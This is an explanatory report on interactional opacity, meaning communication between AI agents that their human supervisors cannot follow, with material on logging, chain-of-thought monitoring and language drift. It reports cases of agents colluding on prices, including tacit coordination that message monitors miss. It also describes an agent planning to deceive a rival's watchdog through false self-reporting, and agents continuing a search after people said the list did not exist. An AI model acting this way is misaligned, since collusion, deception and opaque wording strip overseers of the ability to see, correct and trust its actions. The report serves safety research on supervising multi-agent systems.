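# Interactional opacity: how communication between AI agents can become hard for people to follow

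## How AI agents talk to each other and who reads along

Interactional opacity occurs when AI agents continue to act coherently on each other's messages but a person reading those messages can no longer follow them. It has become a practical concern in AI safety because agents built on language models increasingly work in groups. The agents coordinate by writing to one another, and the people responsible for them supervise them partly by reading these messages, most of which are currently in English or another human language.

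### From one agent to many

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a booking form, and observes the outcome before starting again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent under this definition. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes into new input. Because the model itself only takes in and produces text, much of what an agent does passes through writing at some point, so a supervisor has something to read.

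Even an agent's memory is often a document. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat, email and documents. Each agent begins a session with a prompt containing its current goal, the recent chat and its memory file. It reasons about what to do next, then takes one action, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions it has to decide what to add to the memory file, and when the file gets too long, it writes a summary and continues from that.

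Two or more agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Reid and colleagues count any channel with this effect, whether it is a written message, a structured request from one program to another, or a folder that both agents can open. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), written for developers, describes the common arrangements. These differ mainly in which agents pass information to which, and that also determines how hard the communication is to trace.

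The most widely useful arrangement has one agent act as orchestrator. It splits a job into pieces, assigns them to helpers (called "subagents") and combines their results. In a review of new code, for instance, one helper looks for security holes while another checks whether the tests cover the change. Each helper works from its own text and returns only a condensed result. Details often disappear after a few handoffs, but a reader can still follow the orchestrator's decisions in order.

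Other systems put the agents on a shared channel. Each agent subscribes to certain topics, and a router delivers the matching messages. In Anthropic's example of a security team's system, one agent sorts incoming alerts, others investigate them, and another decides on the response. One alert can set off events across five agents, and someone who wants to know what happened has to piece the sequence together from separate records.

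In a third arrangement, agents share a memory. They read from and write to the same database or document without a coordinator, so one agent can influence another without sending it a message. Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list. An observer who read only the chat would have missed the file's role in sustaining the error.

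### What a message looks like

In an invented example, a bakery uses a buying agent to order supplies, and its flour supplier uses a scheduling agent to plan deliveries. The buying agent writes: "We need 40 sacks by Friday. The yard gate closes at three." The scheduling agent answers that Thursday at 10:30 is free and asks whether the bakery has a forklift. The buying agent replies that it doesn't, but that two people can unload by hand, and the scheduling agent books the slot. Each agent is the other's partner, which here means the agent that receives a message and acts on it. The baker is an outside observer, who takes no part in the exchange but could read the record, understand every word and notice that the delivery is booked for a public holiday.

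Agents also exchange forms. Reid and colleagues describe a company chatbot that asks a booking agent, in one plain-text sentence, for a flight to Sydney and two nights in a hotel. The request is accurate but leaves out where the traveller lives. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with a field for the departure airport, the empty field would have stopped the booking until somebody filled it in. Reid and colleagues strongly recommend such forms. Forms still need interpretation, however, because two organisations can attach different meanings to a field labelled "deadline".

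Language-model agents use natural language with each other as well as with people because their developers trained the models on enormous amounts of human writing, as Schmidt Sciences' *AI agents evolve their own languages* (2026) explains. Engineers who connect ordinary programs usually design a message format and write down what each part means, but nobody did this for the agents' free-text messages. Reid and colleagues call it "somewhat fortuitous" that today's agents reason in language people can interpret. Developers found the readability of the messages useful, but it is a by-product of training, and no specification requires it.

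A pricing experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how useful reading agents' messages can be. Three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs competed as sellers, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent told the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anyone reading the channel could have recognised a cartel without special training. But when the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board, and reading messages would not reveal that kind of coordination.

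### What an agent writes for itself

Besides its messages, an agent usually produces a chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model writes to work towards a decision before it answers or acts. In the bakery case, the buying agent might write: "Stock lasts until Monday. Ask for Friday to leave some slack, and don't mention the slack." The scheduling agent receives only the request for Friday. A supervisor with access to both texts can see what the buying agent asked for, why it asked, and what it left out.

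OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and final answers alone. A case from Anthropic supports this claim. Researchers gave three copies of one model the same software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents took one another for saboteurs and began to fight. In one run, an agent writing in Rust planned to make its program report itself as TypeScript, a rival's language, "so the TS watchdog thinks it's the TS backend (camouflage)". The watchdog was the rival's automatic guard, and the report would have looked to the rival like routine good news. Only the agent's planning text revealed the deception.

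*Monitoring Monitorability*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, notes that the chain of thought does not represent a model's full computation, so what an agent writes down may differ from what drives its choice. Reid and colleagues accept this but still count the chain of thought among the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions, because the model uses it as a scratchpad and cannot solve some tasks without writing certain things out.

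### Who reads, and what for

A message log records what agents send each other. Reid and colleagues want it to include each agent's actions and intermediate results as well, with an identity for every running copy of an agent, because identical copies are otherwise hard to tell apart. They also suggest logging what each agent inferred from the messages it received, so that an investigator can find where a false assumption entered.

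Developers read these logs to find errors, and the messages are a good place to look. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, for example because one withheld information or did not ask for clarification. The flight from the wrong airport is one such failure. Each agent did something defensible, and a reader can see the mistake only by comparing what the first agent wrote with how the second understood it.

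Auditors and investigators read the same log to establish who or what was responsible. Sometimes the record has gaps, or it is complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out. Better record-keeping helps in both situations, but much less when the harm resulted from many individually reasonable actions. In that case there is no decisive step to find, and responsibility has to fall on the whole set of agents or on the people who answer for them.

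A log is also useful while the work is still going on, if somebody reads it in time and has the authority to intervene. According to Reid and colleagues, that person needs to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to a tool, or undo its recent actions. In the AI Village, people repeatedly told the four agents that the contact list did not exist, but the agents kept searching until a person stepped in to end the search. Schmidt Sciences adds that a log can let a person take an agent's place. If the supplier's scheduling agent breaks down on Wednesday evening, a dispatcher can read the thread and carry on from the last message.

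Agents produce text faster than people can read it, and reviewers who face a constant stream of approval requests tend to start approving by reflex. Developers therefore have another model read the text first. OpenAI does this with the coding agents it uses internally. According to IT Brief UK, a trade publication, the company's monitoring model sees entire conversation histories, including chains of thought, and passes on to people only the interactions that look problematic. Less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic goes unmonitored. This filtering makes the volume manageable, but reviewers still have to understand the flagged passages, if only to judge whether the monitor was right.

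The people most affected by an exchange between agents may never see the log. Kozobarich points out that agents increasingly take part in work that affects people's money, health, jobs, legal status and homes. If two agents together turn down a tenant's application, she will probably learn of it from a letter. If she objects, she depends on someone at the landlord's office, a regulator or a court who can read the exchange and tell her what happened.

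### How common teams of agents are

Single agents became ordinary in 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the change to the start of the year, when people without a technical background began to let agents manage their calendars, files and browsers. In McKinsey's annual survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, looked at the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the code-hosting site GitHub at the start of December and found visible signs of an agent in 17.8 per cent. Counting agents that leave no public sign would raise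 this share.

These figures count agents whether or not they work together. The evidence on teams is thinner and mixed. Milburn (2026), in *Enterprise AI*, reports a growing focus on multi-agent systems in usage data that the software company Databricks gathered from more than 20,000 organisations. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, online marketplaces and other firms, found in mid-2026 that organisations often own several agents but rarely connect them on purpose. Where firms do chain agents together to serve customers, typically only one is active at a time, and it passes the whole case to the next. The two findings are compatible, since interest can grow quickly from a low base, but Reid and colleagues describe practice more closely, and their account suggests that deliberate teamwork between agents is still unusual in most businesses. Agents may also interact without anyone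 planning it, for example when two employees' assistants use a shared calendar.

Programming is the clear exception. As early as June 2025, Anthropic described a research product built on a lead agent and parallel helpers. Osmani (2026) reports in *Claude Code Swarms* that the company's coding tool, Claude Code, gained teams of agents in February 2026 that coordinate with each other while they work. Any programmer who uses the tool can now switch on a multi-agent system in a settings file. Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that the median enterprise runs three platforms for coordinating agents at once, so the record of a firm's agent traffic may well be in more than one place.

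Experimental teams are much larger. Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and gave them a shared forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks and left notes for each other in a shared database, and no researcher steered them. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed each of the team's actions afterwards.

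Anthropic's researchers still consider true multi-agent systems to be "in their infancy". They also think it plausible that agents will exchange more messages with each other than people exchange with agents or with other people, possibly before anyone understands how to make such exchanges go well. Supervising that many messages would depend heavily on logs and on models that read them before people do. The logs are useful because they are in ordinary language, but Schmidt Sciences has reported experiments in which agents' language did not stay ordinary.

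## What interactional opacity means

Communication between AI agents is interactionally opaque when the agents understand each other's messages and their actions depend on them, but an outside observer with the same messages cannot work out what they mean. If the agents are confused too, or would have acted the same way without communicating, the problem is not interactional opacity.

Interactional opacity has no settled definition, and researchers use "opaque" for several related things. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) calls a robot "fully opaque" if the person working with it cannot tell which type of robot it is, whatever that person does to find out. This definition does not involve messages between machines. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) does not use the term, but one of its scenarios is closer to the subject of this report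 because communication emerges among the AI agents in a smart electricity grid.

### Testing for each part

Whether a partner has recovered the meaning of a message is a separate question from whether language models understand anything the way people do. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that the receiver completes a communication by understanding it, whatever went on in the sender's mind. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) builds on this idea in its account of language models. A tester can check whether the partner has recovered the meaning by asking it questions whose answers the tester already knows. In the bakery example, the tester would instruct the buying agent to order 40 sacks for Friday, let it choose the wording, and then ask the scheduling agent how many sacks the bakery wants and when.

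*Asymmetric Communication* also objects to talk of meaning between machines. It argues that conventions that emerge among interacting models are stable patterns, and that they count as norms only if people take them up at some stage of oversight. If that is right, a message that no person can follow has regular effects on its receiver but no correct reading in the full sense. This matters to a philosopher of language, but a supervisor can work with a weaker notion of correctness, because the tester's instructions settle whether the scheduling agent got the number of sacks right.

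Checking that actions depend on the messages takes an experiment. Suppose the scheduling agent sends 40 sacks every Thursday because its memory file tells it to. The flour would arrive on time even if the buying agent sent random letters. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes the same difficulty with agents that learn to cooperate by trial and error, where a high reward does not show whether they have learned to coordinate. The test there was to alter an agent's estimate of some factor in its surroundings, such as what another agent is doing, and watch how the whole group responded. This distinguished agents that coordinated from agents that acted independently. A tester can do something similar with messages, for instance by replacing the request for Friday with one for Tuesday and checking whether the delivery day changes.

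Opacity also depends on the observer. A dispatcher with ten years in the flour trade will follow more of the exchange than a new clerk, though the clerk may catch up with a translation program. A claim that an exchange is opaque is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who was reading, with what tools and for how long.

### The comprehension gap

One way to measure interactional opacity is to give the partner and the observer the same messages and ask them the same questions. The comprehension gap is the partner's accuracy minus the observer's, in percentage points. The following figures are invented. If the partner answers 95 per cent of the questions correctly and the observer 40 per cent, the gap is 55 points, and the exchange is opaque. If the partner scores 30 per cent and the observer 28, the gap is only 2 points, but the exchange is confused, because guessing alone yields 25 per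 cent on four-option questions and neither has understood much. The gap would also be 2 points in a readable exchange where the partner scores 95 per cent and the observer 93, so it means little without the two accuracies.

The partner should also answer the questions once without seeing the messages. If it gets 80 per cent right from its memory file alone and 95 per cent right with the messages, the messages account for only 15 percentage points of its score.

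People who overhear a conversation can also understand less of it than those taking part, even when the speech is plain. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) recounts an experiment published in 1989 by the psychologists Schober and Clark, in which one person described pictures so that another could match a set of cards. Listeners who could reply matched the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word but could not speak matched about 80 per cent in the first round and about 90 per cent by the fourth. Other overhearers, whose recordings began with the third round, matched only 68 to 73 per cent, even though they could stop and restart the tape.

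The addressees did better because they could work out with the speaker what a description meant, while the overhearers had to guess. A ten-point gap between two agents and their supervisor would therefore not be surprising. The late listeners' scores also suggest that an auditor who opens a log halfway through is at a disadvantage unrelated to AI. A fair test therefore lets the observer read from the first message.

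Real logs rarely come with an answer key. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the observer's half of the measurement without one. The study covers the replies that agents send to the person who asked for the work. A separate model, the reader, is given only what that person has seen. It lists the questions the person would need answered to understand the reply, then searches for the answers and must quote the passage that contains each one. Any question it cannot answer with a quotation counts as a gap in the information. On 300 replies, the reader agreed with the majority of five human annotators 82 per cent of the time.

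By this measure, 46 per cent of 480 replies from eight current models contained at least one expression that the requester could not interpret. The share of unusable replies rises to 54 per cent when it includes those that failed to answer the request or were in the wrong language. Neither figure measures the rate of interactional opacity, because the replies were written to people. However, a reader of this kind could review messages between agents from a supervisor's position.

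### Other reasons a reader may fail to follow

Most writing on opaque AI concerns the inside of a single model. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for computations whose steps a person cannot follow. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, says it occurs when the responsible person cannot survey, in time, the steps from a known input to a useful output. Language models are opaque in this sense to both users and engineers.

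Either condition can occur without the other. Nobody can trace the computation inside the bakery's buying agent, but anyone can read its request for 40 sacks. Warwick Business School compares this to how people, who cannot inspect each other's neural circuitry, explain and predict each other's behaviour by asking for reasons and clarification. Conversely, two ten-line programs that any programmer could check might exchange the numbers 4 and 17, and someone who saw only the numbers would not know what they stood for.

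Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. A company may keep its system secret, the reader may lack technical training, or the system may work in a way that doesn't fit human reasoning even when an expert has the code. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, adopt Burrell's point that opacity depends on users as well as systems. They add that a model may have too many connections for even a competent person to examine.

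Each of these has a counterpart in message logs, and the remedies differ. If the supplier refuses to hand over its half of the conversation, the baker needs a contract or a court order. If the log runs to a million lines, the baker can draw fifty messages at random and spend a week studying them. If those fifty are clear, the difficulty was volume, and more staff or an automatic filter would help. Interactional opacity occurs when a trained observer has the messages and enough time but still cannot work out what they mean.

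A lack of access is easy to mistake for interactional opacity. In one reply that Jiang and colleagues examined, an agent explained a result by citing "R07", its reference number for a paper it had read while working. The requester had never seen the number and could not understand the sentence, but the agent's reading list would have quickly made it clear. An investigator should therefore ask for whatever files the participants had open before calling an exchange opaque.

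Research on robots and automated planning uses several overlapping terms for behaviour that people can interpret, which Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) distinguished in *Explicability?*. Behaviour is legible if it narrows down which goal an agent is pursuing. It is predictable if it narrows down which plan the agent will follow towards a goal the observer already knows. It is explicable if it matches what the observer would expect given that goal. Behaviour can be explicable but hard to predict when several plans would all look sensible.

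All of these terms describe what an observer can infer from an agent's actions, and the observer may not need the messages to do so. If flour arrives every Thursday, the baker can tell what the agents are trying to achieve and what they will do next week, even if their messages have shrunk to strings of symbols. The baker would still not know what they had agreed about price, or what they would do if the mill closed. The agents might also haggle in clear English and still leave the baker unable to guess which day they will settle on.

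Agents might also word their messages to keep a supervisor from understanding them. This is concealment, and establishing it requires different evidence.

### Hard cases

In February 2025, a video of two voice agents booking a hotel for a wedding spread widely online. After a few sentences of English, one agent said it was an AI, and the two switched to rapid electronic chirps. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko had built the system, called GibberLink, at a hackathon held by the voice-software company ElevenLabs. The company later promoted it as "AI's secret language".

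The agents chirped because the developers had told both of them to switch to a sound-based protocol if they believed the other was an AI, according to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*. The agents did not invent this protocol, which came from ggwave, an existing open-source library for sending data as sound. Starkov compared it to the dial-up modems of the 1980s. Each device showed parts of the conversation as text, and the project page, quoted in *First CHECK THIS OUT!*, invited people to play the video to ggwave's web demo to see all the messages decoded.

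A person listening to GibberLink in the hotel lobby would understand nothing, but the decoder restores exactly what the agents sent, so GibberLink is not opaque to an observer who has it. Latent communication, in which agents pass each other internal numerical states, is a harder case because there may be no original sentence to restore.

During the Second World War, Navajo soldiers known as code talkers sent American military messages in a code based on the Navajo language. These exchanges met every condition of interactional opacity for an enemy listener, because the receiver understood the messages and troops moved accordingly, but the listener could learn nothing even from a perfect recording. The same messages were not opaque to American commanders, because the code talkers could turn them back into English.

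The linguist Mark Baker used the case to illustrate a paradox. Languages are similar enough that a person can learn two and translate between them, yet so different that studying texts in an unknown language may not reveal what they mean. Thousands of intercepted messages might therefore help an observer less than one person who knows the language would. A company that wants to understand two agents may have no such person to hire, and would then have to rely on one of the agents, or a similar model, to interpret.

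Specialists' jargon is a milder case. If one nurse tells another that bed four is "NPO for a ten o'clock lap chole," both understand that the patient must not eat or drink before an operation to remove the gallbladder. The patient's brother at the bedside does not, but any other nurse could explain it to him, or he could look up the terms in a medical dictionary. The exchange is opaque to him but not to the hospital, which is the observer that matters if something goes wrong.

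Agents also develop jargon that often nobody outside the exchange knows. Jiang and colleagues found that more than 40 per cent of the unusable replies contained labels the agent had coined during its work. More than half of these labels had first appeared in the agent's own files, its project memory or the instructions it sent to its tools. Anthropic noticed a similar habit in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. The model sometimes wrote densely, as if the reader shared its context, and its notes in code tended to mention details a reader wouldn't have. Prompting could correct this.

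An observer can look up a coined label if the agent's files define it. But when the partners have settled on a usage that neither wrote down, the observer has to reconstruct it from examples, and jargon starts to become interactional opacity.

One strange case involves agents that had no set task. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of the model, which were given open-ended prompts along the lines of "You have complete freedom". The copies soon began to discuss consciousness, a word that appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. They then thanked each other profusely, and most conversations turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space in place of sentences. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual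 bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a process tends to settle into from many starting points.

The exchange looks opaque because an observer can't say what a row of spirals means. The partner probably couldn't either. Nobody had given the sender a fact to convey, so there was nothing to check an interpretation against, and each message led only to another message. The copies' behaviour also suggests that they had run out of things to discuss. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phrases and emoji began.

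Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the drift as a feedback loop. Training gives the model a slight leaning towards warmth and spiritual talk, and each copy returns the other's leaning a little more strongly, so a small bias grows. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish called this roughly right but stressed how uncertain the causes are. A simple loop should make the conversations ever more excited, but they pass through a manic stage and then go quiet.

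Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that the pattern extends beyond Claude and beyond spirituality. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics and converted each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style. After they subtracted the effect of the topic, each model's final replies clustered together, apart from those of every other model. How a long conversation ends seems to depend a good deal on which model is talking. To the extent that a closing message can be predicted from the model's name, it gives its recipient little new information.

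The bliss conversations do affect models' later behavior. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, placed the finished dialogue before a series of harmful requests, and counted safe responses. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve, and it rose more after dialogues that had reached the bliss state. But the dialogues that reached it came mostly from different models than those that didn't, so the bliss state may not explain the larger rise. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a dialogue about arithmetic also made harmful answers harder to obtain. A text can evidently change a model's behavior without conveying anything specific. To find out whether bliss conversations do convey something specific, a tester could swap the late messages of two of them and see whether either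 partner responds differently.

How common the bliss state is now depends on how researchers identify it. Anthropic looked for endings made up of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and found them in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations with itself but in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji, and more than half of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model assign each stretch of dialogue to a phase, and counted meditative language as well as symbols. They found the bliss state in four of the seven models they tried: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

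Agents working on a task can drift the same way. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, where Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, about 13 per cent of interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns. A supervisor who finds such a passage in a work log has to check whether the other agent got any information from it before concluding that the agents have their own language.

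## Why agents' wording moves away from ordinary language

Language-model agents start out in English, which their partners know and their supervisors can read. An agent that suddenly switched to private symbols would confuse its partner, so each agent has a reason to keep using English. For wording to drift, both partners have to change how they write, and the change has to help them or at least do no harm.

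An agent's wording can change through its context or through training. The context is everything the model takes in before it writes, such as a partner's last message or a note in a memory file. New text in the context changes the agent's wording within a conversation, and the change disappears if someone deletes that text. Training changes the model's numerical weights, so a habit acquired in training appears in every later conversation, and the logs of those conversations don't show how it began.

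### Two codes that work equally well

Words mean what they do by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the analysis that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. Roughly, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do, even though a different regularity would have worked as well. Driving on the right is an example. Lewis also required everyone to know all this and to know that the others know it, which is hard to apply to software. Ruth Millikan's rival account drops that requirement and treats a convention as a pattern that people reproduce mainly because there is a precedent for it. Her account suits language models better because they readily continue patterns in their context.

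Lewis used a simple game to study how signals get their meaning. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends a signal. The receiver acts, and both benefit if the action fits the facts. Lewis's example was the sexton who hung lanterns in a belfry to tell Paul Revere whether the British were coming by land or by sea.

*Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) starts with the smallest version, which has two states, two signals and two acts. Suppose the bakery takes deliveries at the yard gate on half of all days and at the street door on the rest. The buying agent knows today's entrance but can send the scheduling agent only a 0 or a 1. Both agents score 1 if the driver goes to the right entrance and 0 if not. Leaving aside agents that ignore the facts or the signal, each agent has two possible habits. The average scores for each combination are as follows.

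| | Scheduling agent takes 0 as yard, 1 as street | Scheduling agent takes 0 as street, 1 as yard |
|---|---|---|
| Buying agent sends 0 for yard, 1 for street | 1 | 0 |
| Buying agent sends 0 for street, 1 for yard | 0 | 1 |

Lewis called each of the two successful pairings a signalling system. If one agent changes its habit alone, the score falls from 1 to 0, but if both change together, it stays at 1. Skyrms points out that in larger games too, swapping the messages around in the same way for both players never changes the payoffs.

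An outside observer who sees only a string of 0s and 1s can't tell which system the agents are using, because each symbol appears about half the time under both. A longer string wouldn't help. The observer would have to see where the driver went or, if the bakery used one entrance more often than the other, know which one and match the more common symbol to it.

Philosophers disagree about how partners settle on one system. Lewis thought they often choose whichever option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling had asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Skyrms argues that chance is enough, because a small accidental lead for one system can grow until everyone uses it. This matters for supervision because a person may be able to guess a code that stands out to people as well as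 to agents, but has no way to guess the result of an accident.

The signalling game explains why agents' wording can change, but not why agents would move away from English, which already works for communication.

### What partners remember

People stop using full descriptions when they talk about the same thing repeatedly. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied this with eight pairs of Stanford students. An opaque screen separated the partners, who each had the same 12 cards showing abstract figures made from tangram pieces. One partner, the director, described the figures in order so that the other, the matcher, could put the cards in the same sequence. They could talk as much as they liked and played six rounds, with a new order each time.

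In the first round, one director described a figure as someone "who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round this had become "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs misplaced only 2 per cent of the cards.

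Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the change through common ground, the knowledge that partners know they share. A speaker offers a description, and the listener accepts it, asks for more, or suggests another. Once both have accepted "the ice skater", the director can use the phrase without repeating the details. The share of placements that took only one description and a simple acceptance rose from 18 per cent in the first round to 84 per cent in the last.

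The falling number of cards explains only part of why descriptions got shorter. As a round goes on, fewer cards remain, so the director needs fewer words to single one out. If nothing else were involved, descriptions would shorten from the first card to the last by the same amount in every round. They shortened by 4.6 words per card in the first round but by only 0.4 in the sixth. By then the pairs had settled on their phrases, and the number of remaining cards hardly mattered. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier study by Krauss and Weinheimer, which found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

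*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who first used 54 words to refer to a figure, then 11 in the third round and 4 in the sixth. The paper also lists several other studies with the same pattern.

A message log or memory file can give two agents a similar shared history. The resulting wording is compressed but not necessarily opaque. "The ice skater" consists of ordinary words, and anyone who read the first round knows which figure it refers to. An auditor who joins at the sixth round, like Schober and Clark's late overhearers, can catch up by reading from the start if someone kept the early messages.

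Nobody had accepted the coined labels that Jiang and colleagues found in agents' replies, whereas a student director could rely on a short phrase because the matcher had accepted it.

### The price of a long message

According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, conversation partners try to minimise their joint effort. People have a reason to be brief because talking takes time and attention, but it is less obvious that a language model has a comparable reason.

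Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, found a case in which messages got longer. They gave copies of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, an artificial language with random names for groups of coloured shapes. Three shapes, three colours and three quantities made 27 possible combinations. The two agents took turns naming a target and picking it out from among four others. Their weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only from a list of names in the prompt, which the program updated as they played.

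The agents understood each other about 70 per cent of the time in the first round and about 75 per cent later, but the increase was not statistically significant. Their language became more regular. In the most structured of the 15 simulations, names ending in "su" meant one item and names ending in "pepi" meant two. But the names grew longer from round to round, whereas people in similar experiments usually shorten theirs.

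The researchers then passed the languages down the generations, a method linguists call iterated learning. Each new pair of agents learned some of the names the previous generation had produced, used them, and passed on the result. Over six chains of eight generations, the languages became much easier for the model to learn, as they do with people, but communication didn't improve. The languages also became even longer and more ambiguous, with the average share of distinct names falling from about 71 per cent in the first generation to 52 per cent in the last.

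Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the pressure that human memory puts on a language. Its context had room for about 8,200 tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes), and the experiment never filled it. They also mention that, because the model always produced its most probable continuation, a name it once repeated by mistake might have become more likely to come up again. The experiment tested one model from 2024 on nonsense words, and other models may behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that agents will abbreviate on their own.

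Developers can easily supply the missing pressure. They pay for every token, long messages slow a system down, and an instruction to be concise costs nothing. Suppose a developer scores messages as follows:

score = task success − λ × length

Here λ (lambda) is the price of one token, in units of task success. The figures in this example are invented. A plain English message succeeds 95 per cent of the time and takes 40 tokens, while a private code succeeds 94 per cent of the time and takes 5. With λ at 0.002, the scores are:

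- plain message: 0.95 − 0.002 × 40 = 0.87
- code: 0.94 − 0.002 × 5 = 0.93

The code scores higher overall even though it is slightly worse at the task. This holds for any length penalty above about 0.0003 per token, which is the 0.01 of lost success divided by the 35 tokens saved. So even a small length penalty can favour a code that works nearly as well as ordinary language.

If the developer subtracts 0.10 from the score of any message that a person can't read, the code's score drops to 0.83 and the plain message scores higher. Any deduction above 0.06 would be enough. But if the length penalty doubles to 0.004 per token, the plain message scores 0.79 and the code scores 0.82, even after the same 0.10 deduction. A developer who raises the length penalty therefore has to check whether the penalty for unreadable wording is still large enough.

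Messages can also be short without being in code. Suppose "40 sacks Fri, before 3" takes 10 tokens and succeeds 94.5 per cent of the time. With the original penalty per token, it scores 0.925, almost as much as the unpenalised code, and the baker can read it. Much of the reduction in length comes from leaving out unnecessary words. Cutting the last few tokens is riskier, because it may help the agents only slightly while making the message impossible for an observer to understand. The score doesn't reflect that loss unless the developer includes it.

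### Training on the task alone

Within a conversation, an agent may shorten its messages because it was instructed to be concise. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the outcome of each attempt and adjusts the model to make whatever scored well more likely. If the score depends only on how well the task was done, the model isn't penalized for wording that departs from English.

Skyrms describes a simple version of this process with urns and coloured balls. The sender has one urn for each state and draws a ball from the urn for the current state to decide which signal to send. The receiver has one urn for each signal and draws a ball from the urn for the signal it received to decide how to act. If the action is right, each player adds another ball of the colour it drew to the urn it drew from. With two equally likely states, the players provably reach a signalling system with probability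 one. They don't need to understand the game or each other. Which of the two systems they reach depends on the early draws.

The best-known case of drift in training involves two Facebook chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the research paper on the project, reports that bots could learn to negotiate by imitating a large collection of human conversations, and that they did much better if the researchers also trained them to get a good deal. In one famous exchange, a bot named Bob wrote "I can can I I everything else", and the other, Alice, replied "balls have zero to me to me", repeating "to me" several more times.

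According to eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, the bots received points for efficiency but not for keeping to English. Dhruv Batra, a researcher on the project, said that agents in this position "will drift off understandable language and invent codewords for themselves". For example, an agent might repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of something.

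Newspapers presented this as a company shutting down its AI. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking in their own language* quoted the robotics professor Kevin Warwick, who warned that similar behaviour in military robots could be lethal. Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017) notes that Batra called the sensational coverage irresponsible. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded*, reported Batra's clarification that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots to use English. A Facebook spokesperson told eWEEK that the private wording wasn't what the team had set out to study and was interfering with the experiment.

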